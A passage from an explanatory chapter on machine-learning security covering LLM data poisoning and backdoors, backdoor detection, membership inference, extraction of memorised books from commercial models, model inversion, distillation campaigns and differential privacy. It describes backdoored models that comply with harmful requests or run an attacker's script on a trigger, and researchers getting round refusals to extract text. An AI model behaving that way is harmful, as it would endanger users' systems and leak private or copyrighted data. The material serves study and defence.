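To measure the backdoor's effect, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The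 backdoor also appeared after models of each size had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

The same pattern held for other behaviours. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers planted a trigger that switched the output from English to German. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, however, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, depending on the step size.

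The figure of 250 was measured for a harmless behaviour that is easy to learn. Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew whether the pattern would hold in larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It also argued that attackers are limited more by access to the training data than by the number of documents they can produce, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The estimate for web comments weakens this argument because it suggests that access is easier to get than it seemed.

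Souly and colleagues also did not establish whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. They gave some models with the English-to-German backdoor extra training on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But that training directly countered the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to counter.

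### Harmful actions and planted opinions

In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied an attack intended to take over a user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they poisoned up to 0.1%. Using only clean data, they then trained each model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. An attacker can change that script at any time, so he doesn't have to decide in advance what damage to do.

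One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker. The table shows how often the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt, after all the clean training.

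| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger. These results came from documents that stated the rule in plain prose, such as a note about a software update. Sample conversations showing the behaviour were much less effective, reaching 3.2% with the folder path and zero with the rare string in the largest model.

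These results make it more credible that a harmful backdoor can survive later training, but they do not show that 250 poisoned documents are enough to produce harmful behaviour. A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run of the largest model. Because Hu and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, their main comparison can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

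Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite relation to size when they planted opinions, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data cut this gap to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it cut the gap only from 18.6 to 7.4 points. The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither result refutes the other. An opinion with no trigger may be easier to remove because ordinary fine-tuning keeps training the same kind of answer, whereas clean data seldom contains a trigger. None of these experiments used a model above 13 billion parameters, so applying their results to the largest commercial models is an extrapolation.

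### Checking where data came from and what it contains

Provenance checks depend on a developer being able to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. Carlini and colleagues countered the expired-address attack by supplying integrity checks for a popular downloading tool, which can detect that a file has changed since the dataset's maker recorded it. They proposed countering last-minute edits by taking snapshots in random order, or by holding back new content until moderators have had time to reverse it. Neither measure helps if the content was already poisoned when the maker first collected it. The hospitals have excellent records of where their scans came from, but these don't reveal whether a radiologist, who is a legitimate source, is dishonest. Under federated learning, the coordinating server cannot check the scans either.

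Filtering works only when poisoned documents look different from clean ones, so it can catch random gibberish more easily than a false rule in a software note. Graf and colleagues found that their planted comments passed the quality filters about as often as real ones. They also tried having a language model rewrite web pages before training, as some developers do. The rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

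A filter also has to catch nearly everything. If 250 documents are enough and a filter removes 99% of poisoned ones, the attacker needs to get 25,000 documents to the filter, which is more work but not impossible. Developers could drop all user comments, as Graf and colleagues suggest, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. That would close this route but would also discard a good deal of honest writing.

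Because no one can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict and check an agent's actions, as with prompt injection. This does not help with the hospitals' scan model, whose only action is to give an answer.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

A hospital that downloads a model usually has the weights but not the training data. Trigger reconstruction tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself, a problem the US TrojAI research programme also worked on. Microsoft's method uses the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Its scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally open a conversation and picks out suspicious phrases from the output. It then ranks each phrase by how far it draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how strongly it forces a single fixed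 reply. A partial reconstruction can be enough, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and less well when the outputs vary, as with insecure code. Anyone who can only query a model online cannot use it.

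Microsoft's scanner also assumes that the trigger is a phrase the model might repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's sampling step, but the later steps can't rank a trigger that sampling doesn't find.

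Weight inspection means searching a model's weights for traces of the trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights of a fine-tuned model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The two models tested had only about 350 million parameters each, and the method assumes that the attacker has not tried to evade detection. When Khilar added a penalty during training to suppress the signal, the trigger no longer came first in the final ranking. Traces of it remained in particular parts of all eight penalised models, but Khilar has not yet found a rule that reliably identifies them. Defences against prompt injection showed the same pattern under adaptive attacks, though here the defence's inventor carried out the attack.

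A backdoor may be hard to remove even after it has been found. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, planted triggers that made models continue English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate components, and found components that distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. Some of these components had no effect on the language switch, but suppressing certain others stopped it. The researchers had chosen the triggers themselves, which gave them a large advantage over a hospital that only suspects a backdoor.

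### Limiting what a few records can do

Robust statistics is designed to limit how far bad records can move a result. The median is the simplest example. If five hospitals report average tumour sizes of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 500 millimetres, the mean is about 116 and the median is 20. Similar methods for training models assume that most records are clean and that the clean records follow a regular pattern. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, point out that the resulting guarantees mostly concern average accuracy and do not cover any particular input. This is a serious gap for defending against backdoors, which barely change average accuracy. In the ten-record example, the poisoned scans also have ordinary shadows, so a method that discards extreme shadow values would keep all ten.

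Levine and Feizi's method gives a guarantee for each input. It divides the training records into groups, trains one model on each group, and counts each model's prediction as one vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a group based only on its content, so adding one record changes one group and at most one vote. If 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "tumour", an attacker who inserted 19 records could at worst narrow the vote to 51 to 49. Altering an existing record counts as one removal and one insertion, so it may change two votes.

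*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool the models if they were trained on clean data. A white square that covers the tumour would fool a clean model too, and protecting the training data cannot prevent that.

The method assumes a limit on the number of poisoned records, and its drawback is that each model sees only a small part of the data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 easily classified handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set with 50,000 training photographs, the same guarantee held against nine. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant lets every model learn from all the images but only its own group's labels. The guarantee for CIFAR-10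 then holds against over 300 changed labels.

Finite Aggregation (2022) improves the guarantee of earlier partitioning defences by using each record in several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that the number of poisoned records any defence can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of records needed to learn the task. If this is true, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the learning method makes the best use of its data. Differential privacy also limits the effect of poisoning.

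For large language models, a guarantee against 250 inserted documents would take more than 500 separately trained models, even with unanimous votes. Each would get only about half a billion of the 260 billion tokens that the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on. Training one model per hospital and letting the five models vote would limit a dishonest hospital to one vote, however many scans it poisoned, but none of the hospitals has enough scans to train a model alone.

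## Recovering private data or the model itself

Unlike poisoning, which adds something to a model, four other attacks extract information from it. An attacker may be able to attempt any of these four with an ordinary customer account, but they recover different information and harm different people.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker recovers | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A particular record, and the model's answer for it | Whether that record was in the training data | The person the record describes |
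| Training-data extraction | Text or images that the model generates | Actual passages, images or records | The people described, or a copyright owner |
| Model inversion | The model's scores or weights, sometimes with a few facts about a person | Typical features of a group, or a missing fact | The people who have those features |
| Model extraction | Many inputs and the model's answers to them | A copy of the model's behaviour, or its weights | The model's owner |

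In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and learns whether the model was trained on it. If all the hospitals' training scans came from cancer wards, an insurer who learns that an applicant's scan was among them can infer that the applicant has probably had cancer.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

A model usually has a lower loss on records it was trained on than on similar records outside its training data. The insurer can calculate the loss from the service's output. If the applicant's scan shows a tumour and the service returns a tumour probability of 0.70, the usual formula gives a loss of −ln(0.70), or about 0.36.

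The simplest attack flags a record as training data if its loss is below a fixed threshold. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this produces many false positives because some records are easy for any model. A scan with a large, obvious tumour might have a loss of 0.05 whether or not the hospitals trained on it.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, allows for this. The attacker trains many comparison models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it, and notes each model's loss on that record. The test then asks which group the hospitals' model resembles. Suppose that the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.3 for models trained with the scan and on 0.6 for models trained without it. The observed loss of 0.36 is 0.6 standard deviations from the first centre and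 2.4 from the second, so

likelihood ratio = e^(−0.6²/2) ÷ e^(−2.4²/2) = e^2.7 ≈ 15

A loss of 0.36 is about 15 times as likely if the scan was in the training data, but the applicant may still be unlikely to have been a patient. If one applicant in 100 was, the loss raises the odds from 1:99 to 15:99, which is a probability of about 13%.

The attacker flags a record as a training-set member when the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real members, and differential privacy limits how good this trade-off can be for the attacker.

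### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose the insurer tests 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 were in the training data. The table compares two attacks with the same average accuracy. An attack's average accuracy is the mean of its accuracy on members and its accuracy on non-members.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (share of members flagged) | 60% | 20% |
| False-positive rate (share of non-members flagged) | 40% | 0.1% |
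| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Members flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Non-members flagged | 3,960 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.5% | 67% |

Attack A is almost useless to the insurer, while attack B exposes 20 people with fairly high confidence. So researchers now report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Many also report the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but the AUC, like average accuracy, can hide the difference between A and B.

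### How well it works on language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train the comparison models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on a public collection of web text. Most of their attacks used 128 comparison models. When they trained each model in a single pass, on the amount of text considered efficient for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable.

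These models are small by commercial standards. But the attacker in the experiment knew how the target was trained and could use text from the same pool, so attacks with fewer resources should do no better on similar models.

Repeated passes through the data raised the AUC. For a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. At very low false-positive rates, however, the true-positive rate was sometimes lower after the later passes, so the higher AUC would not necessarily let an insurer identify more people with confidence. The hospitals' model also goes through its scans many times, so the weak results on single-pass language models are little reassurance for the hospitals.

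Fine-tuned models are a more promising target, since developers often fine-tune on a small dataset for several passes. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets. On one dataset its attack found 19.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and on another it found 2.6% at a rate of 0.1%. At those rates, the attack would flag about 20 members and 99 non-members among the insurer's 10,000 applicants in the first case, and about three members and ten non-members in the second, so most of the flags would still be wrong.

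Some earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 on models that had not been fine-tuned, without training any comparison models. These evaluations required texts known to be inside or outside the training data, and many of the papers sorted texts by date. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages on events after the start of 2023. An attack can do well on this test by recognising recent topics, even if it cannot detect whether a text was in the training data.

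*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed the problem using classifiers that did not use the model under attack. Some looked for dates, and others learned which words were typical of members and non-members. These blind classifiers beat the best published attacks on eight test sets. *SoK* (2024) found systematic differences between members and non-members in all six test sets it examined, and recommends methods such as randomly choosing which records go into training. Hayes and colleagues chose their training records this way, which makes their lower figures more believable.

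*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) removed the difference in dates, tried several attacks on 20 parts of the Pile, a public training set, and found that no single attack worked on all of them. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) attributes such weak results partly to training on huge datasets for only one or a few passes. Membership is also unclear for text, since a news story may be absent from the training data while near-copies of it are present.

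### Memorised text and extractable text

Training-data extraction recovers the training text itself. Researchers usually test for it by giving a model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continues with the document's next 50. A match counts as evidence of memorisation only if the model would be unlikely to write the same words without having trained on them.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this assumption fails. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from pages written later. When a match required only ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. So roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was text the model could predict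 without memorising it. When a match required 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

They also separate what a model has memorised from what an attacker could realistically obtain. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.001 probability of producing a passage on each attempt, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of extracting it. Cooper and colleagues applied this calculation to *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Passages covering 68.5% of the book had a higher probability than comparable text in a later novel by the same author, which is evidence that the model had memorised them. But only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the remaining passages were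 so improbable that an attacker making 1,000 attempts a second would need several times the age of the universe to extract them.

Measured extraction also depends on how strictly researchers define a match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found that when OLMo 2 32B always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced 0.61% of Wikipedia sequences exactly. Allowing for random choices and up to five token edits raised the figure to 2.57%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models may memorise from 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences.

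### Whole books from open and commercial models

Individual cases can differ greatly from these averages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words, though most models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part.

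Commercial services add safeguards meant to prevent this. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these services in August and September 2025. The table gives the results for the same Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards first? | Approximate cost of the main run |
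|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models were trained, and recovered nothing. They chose different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, so the table isn't a fair ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score reflects that refusal and not necessarily a lack of memorised text.

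In most experiments, the researchers recovered 10% of a book or less, and they had mainly chosen books that Llama was already known to have memorised. The results show that extraction from a commercial service was possible in 2025, but not how often it happens or whether newer models are better protected.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models, after fine-tuning on other books, could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts that some of the output contained genuine extracts hundreds of words long, but rejects the 85–90% figure because it includes matches of as few as five words, pooled from generated text about 100 times the length of the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages to be recovered, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*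 lacked a control with books the models had never seen.

Cooper helped develop a competing method and so is not neutral. Still, the objection is persuasive, because five words is even shorter than the ten tokens that produced so many false positives on Wikipedia. Without a control, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% reflects memorisation.

### Repetition and model size

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorisation, according to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped training sequences by how many copies the data contained, from two to 900. Models rarely reproduced sequences with only a few copies, and the share they reproduced rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies. Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it.

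Larger models memorise more and need fewer repetitions to do it. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that in one family of models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of memorised sequences by 19 percentage points. The 2026 study of near-exact matches found a steeper rise for *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 2 had 240 extractable sequences at 7 billion parameters, 535 at 13 billion, and 4,324 at 70 billion.

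The size of the training set may matter too. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens to study dilution, in which a fixed number of copies has less effect in a larger training set. In poisoning experiments, backdoors showed little such dilution.

Popular novels are unusual because copies and long quotations appear all over the web. A patient's letter might appear only once, so the results for books are better evidence about copyright than about privacy. The hospitals could still create the same problem by fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand letters, because each pass through the data repeats every letter.

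Membership inference can also identify a record that extraction is unlikely to recover. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack by Hayes and colleagues ranked most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Recovering even the most extractable of these with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts. An attacker may therefore be able to tell that a model was trained on a patient's letter even if the model never repeats it.

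### Model inversion

Model inversion reconstructs features rather than exact records. One version resembles an evasion attack without the limit on how much the input can change. The attacker starts with a blank image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the model's score for a chosen answer. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues used this approach on a face-recognition model to reconstruct recognisable images of people's faces, given only their names.

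The harm from inverting a model depends on what each of its answers represents. In a face-recognition model, each answer may represent one person, so a typical image for that answer looks like that person. Inverting the hospitals' model would produce a blurred pattern typical of tumours, which identifies nobody. By contrast, a federated-learning server may recover individual scans from updates.

In another version, the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants the missing part. Suppose a model recommends a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and one gene. For a woman of known age and weight, it recommends 30 mg if she carries a certain variant of the gene and 50 mg if she doesn't. An attacker who learns that her dose is 30 mg can infer that she carries the variant.

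This inference would work just as well for a woman who was never in the training data. It exposes something private about her, but it relies on a general medical relationship the model learned, not on her record. To show that training data leaked, researchers would have to find that inversion works better on people in the training set than on similar people outside it. The hospitals could make inversion harder by rounding or withholding the model's scores, but some defences may also affect the model's resistance to evasion.

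### Copying a model through its interface

A very simple model can be copied exactly. If a service ran the 1,000-weight model from the evasion example and returned its score, an attacker could send 1,000 images, each with a different single pixel white and the rest black, and read off one weight from each score. The hospitals' model has millions of weights that interact, so a competitor would more likely send it many scans and train a new model to give the same answers.

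Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

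Other developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies were bypassing its access restrictions through third-party services, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google DeepMind reported theft of intellectual property from its systems but did not name a culprit, according to Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*.

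In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that US companies also use distillation, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

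The evidence for large-scale collection is fairly strong, since several companies reported it and Anthropic says others corroborated some of its findings. But Anthropic did not publish its logs, and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, which is doubtful because OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Neither document measures how much the collected answers improved the Chinese models, so the claim that distillation was the core of their development remains unproven.

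### Rate limits, detection and watermarks

A rate limit caps how much each account can use a service. By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged about 670 exchanges in total, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Rate limits are even less useful against membership inference, because the insurer needs only one answer for each applicant.

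Detection relies on patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar requests for the same skill. Anthropic used such patterns to discover MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Resellers make detection harder by mixing these requests with unrelated customers' traffic, and the advisory describes systems that automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. Some developers also buy records of conversations from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In that case, the model's owner may see no unusual traffic.

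The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. This would harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected, and according to the advisory, distillers already check answer quality to detect such measures.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words. A model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the pattern, which could help the original model's owner prove that someone copied it. But a watermark does not prevent copying, and a distiller can weaken it by paraphrasing the answers or mixing them with other data. A watermark would also be hard to use for the hospitals' scan service, because an answer such as 0.83 leaves little room for a hidden pattern.

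## Differential privacy and what it guarantees

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals about its training data, and the limit holds for every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Watermarks, rate limits and account bans can make an attack slower or easier to trace, but they do not provide this limit. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a definition that many methods can satisfy.

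### The definition

A randomised program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In the hospital example, M is the program that trains the model. D might be all the hospitals' scans, and D′ the same scans without one patient's. S can be any set of results, such as all the models that give that patient's scan a tumour probability above 0.70. Pr means probability, which comes from the program's random noise and not from the data. The number e is about 2.718.

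The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can change these probabilities. At ε = 0, her scan makes no difference to them. At ε = 0.1, including her scan can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1, about 2.7 times. The rule also holds with D and D′ swapped, so leaving her scan out can't make any result more likely by more than the same factor.

The count of rare tumours from the first section shows how noise achieves this. It rose from 61 on Monday to 62 on Tuesday, when one patient joined. Suppose the hospitals add noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve, with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1, the chance of publishing 62 or more is 50% if the true count is 62 and 18.4% if it is 61. The ratio is 2.7, the most the definition allows, so a published 62 is only weak evidence that the new patient has the tumour.

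Privacy budgets add up across published results. For patients who were in the records on both days, the two noisy counts give a total ε of 2. Further calculations on a published result use no more of the budget unless they go back to the records.

The other number, δ (delta), is a small allowance that lets programs use more convenient kinds of noise. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that δ has no direct interpretation and that people often misread it. The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) illustrates the danger of a large δ with a program that picks one of 50,000 patients at random and publishes her whole record. This program satisfies the definition if δ is just above 1 in 50,000, so a sensible δ is far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

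### The limit on membership inference

Let S be all the models that would make an attacker flag the patient as a member. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is his true-positive rate, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is his false-positive rate, and the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The swapped version of the rule gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. The table uses the lower of the two limits, with δ close to zero.

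| ε | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.074% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 30% |

At ε = 1, an insurer who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most 2.7% of the members of the training set, compared with 1% by random guessing. At ε = 8, the limit rises to nearly all of them. These limits apply even if the insurer has the model's weights and every other patient's record.

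Differential privacy also limits how much an attacker can learn about one applicant. If one applicant in 100 was in the training data, the most revealing result possible at ε = 1 can raise the probability that a particular applicant was included from 1% to 2.7%. At ε = 8, it could raise the probability to 97%. The likelihood ratio of 15 in the earlier example is possible only if ε is at least 2.7.

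### Training a model with differential privacy

Ordinary training has no limit on how far one unusual scan can move the weights. Differentially private gradient descent changes each round of training to impose one:

1. **Sample a batch.** The program includes each scan with a small fixed probability, such as 1%.
2. **Clip each scan's gradient.** It calculates a separate gradient for every scan and shortens any that exceed a set length. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5, stays as it is.
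3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, to every weight's total. The standard deviation is the clipping limit times a number called the noise multiplier.
4. **Update the weights.** It divides the noisy total by the expected batch size and takes a step in the usual way.
5. **Account for the budget.** It works out how much privacy the training has used so far, and stops before the total exceeds the limit.

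Noise can hide a scan's contribution only if that contribution has a maximum size, which clipping sets. The noise added to the summed gradients doesn't depend on batch size, so a larger batch reduces the noise in the average. With a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 4, the noise in each weight's average gradient is 0.04 for a batch of 100 and 0.0004 for a batch of 10,000. But larger batches take more computation and include each scan more often, which uses more of the privacy budget.

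Privacy accounting made the method practical. Random sampling helps, because a scan with a 1% chance of being in a batch usually contributes nothing to that step. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) explains that, with this sampling, the total ε grows with the square root of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) compared its accounting method, the moments accountant, with the best earlier one on identical training with identical noise, so any difference in ε came from the proof alone. At a 1% sampling rate, a noise multiplier of 4 and a δ of 0.00001, the older method gave an ε of 9.34 after 100 passes through the data, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. After 400 passes, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55.

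### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model it had trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) describes it as the largest such model with openly available weights at the time. The model's guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 Google chips, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The dataset held 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence entered a batch about four times on average. The δ is no smaller than one divided by the number of sequences, so the formal guarantee would allow a program that publishes a random record. This is less worrying than it looks because the protection from Gaussian noise weakens gradually rather than failing all at once.

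Google checked for memorisation by running the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples, counting exact matches and near matches within an edit distance of 10%. It found no memorisation of either kind, although every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. This result is consistent with the guarantee, though membership inference would have been a stricter test.

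Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
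| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe, rather than from privacy. The largest drop in the table is on TriviaQA, which depends most on remembering particular facts.

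Nobody appears to have released a larger or better privately pretrained model since VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used it in September 2026.

### What counts as one record

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, so the guarantee depends on what the developer counts as a record. Near and Darais consider this choice, the unit of privacy, more important in many ways than ε. If each taxi trip is a record, for example, the guarantee hides whether someone took a particular trip, but the results may still reveal where she lives, because she goes home every night.

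If the hospitals fine-tuned a language model on patients' letters, they could choose among three units.

| Unit | What the guarantee covers | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One stretch of text, such as 1,024 tokens | A diagnosis that appears throughout a long letter |
| Document | One whole letter | A condition that appears in many of a patient's letters |
| Person | All the letters in one patient's file | Details about her in a relative's file |

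A patient's protection weakens in proportion to the number of her letters in the training data. If ε is 1 for each letter and she has six letters, her own ε may be as high as 6. The hospitals could use at most two letters from each patient or add more noise, but either choice would make the model less accurate.

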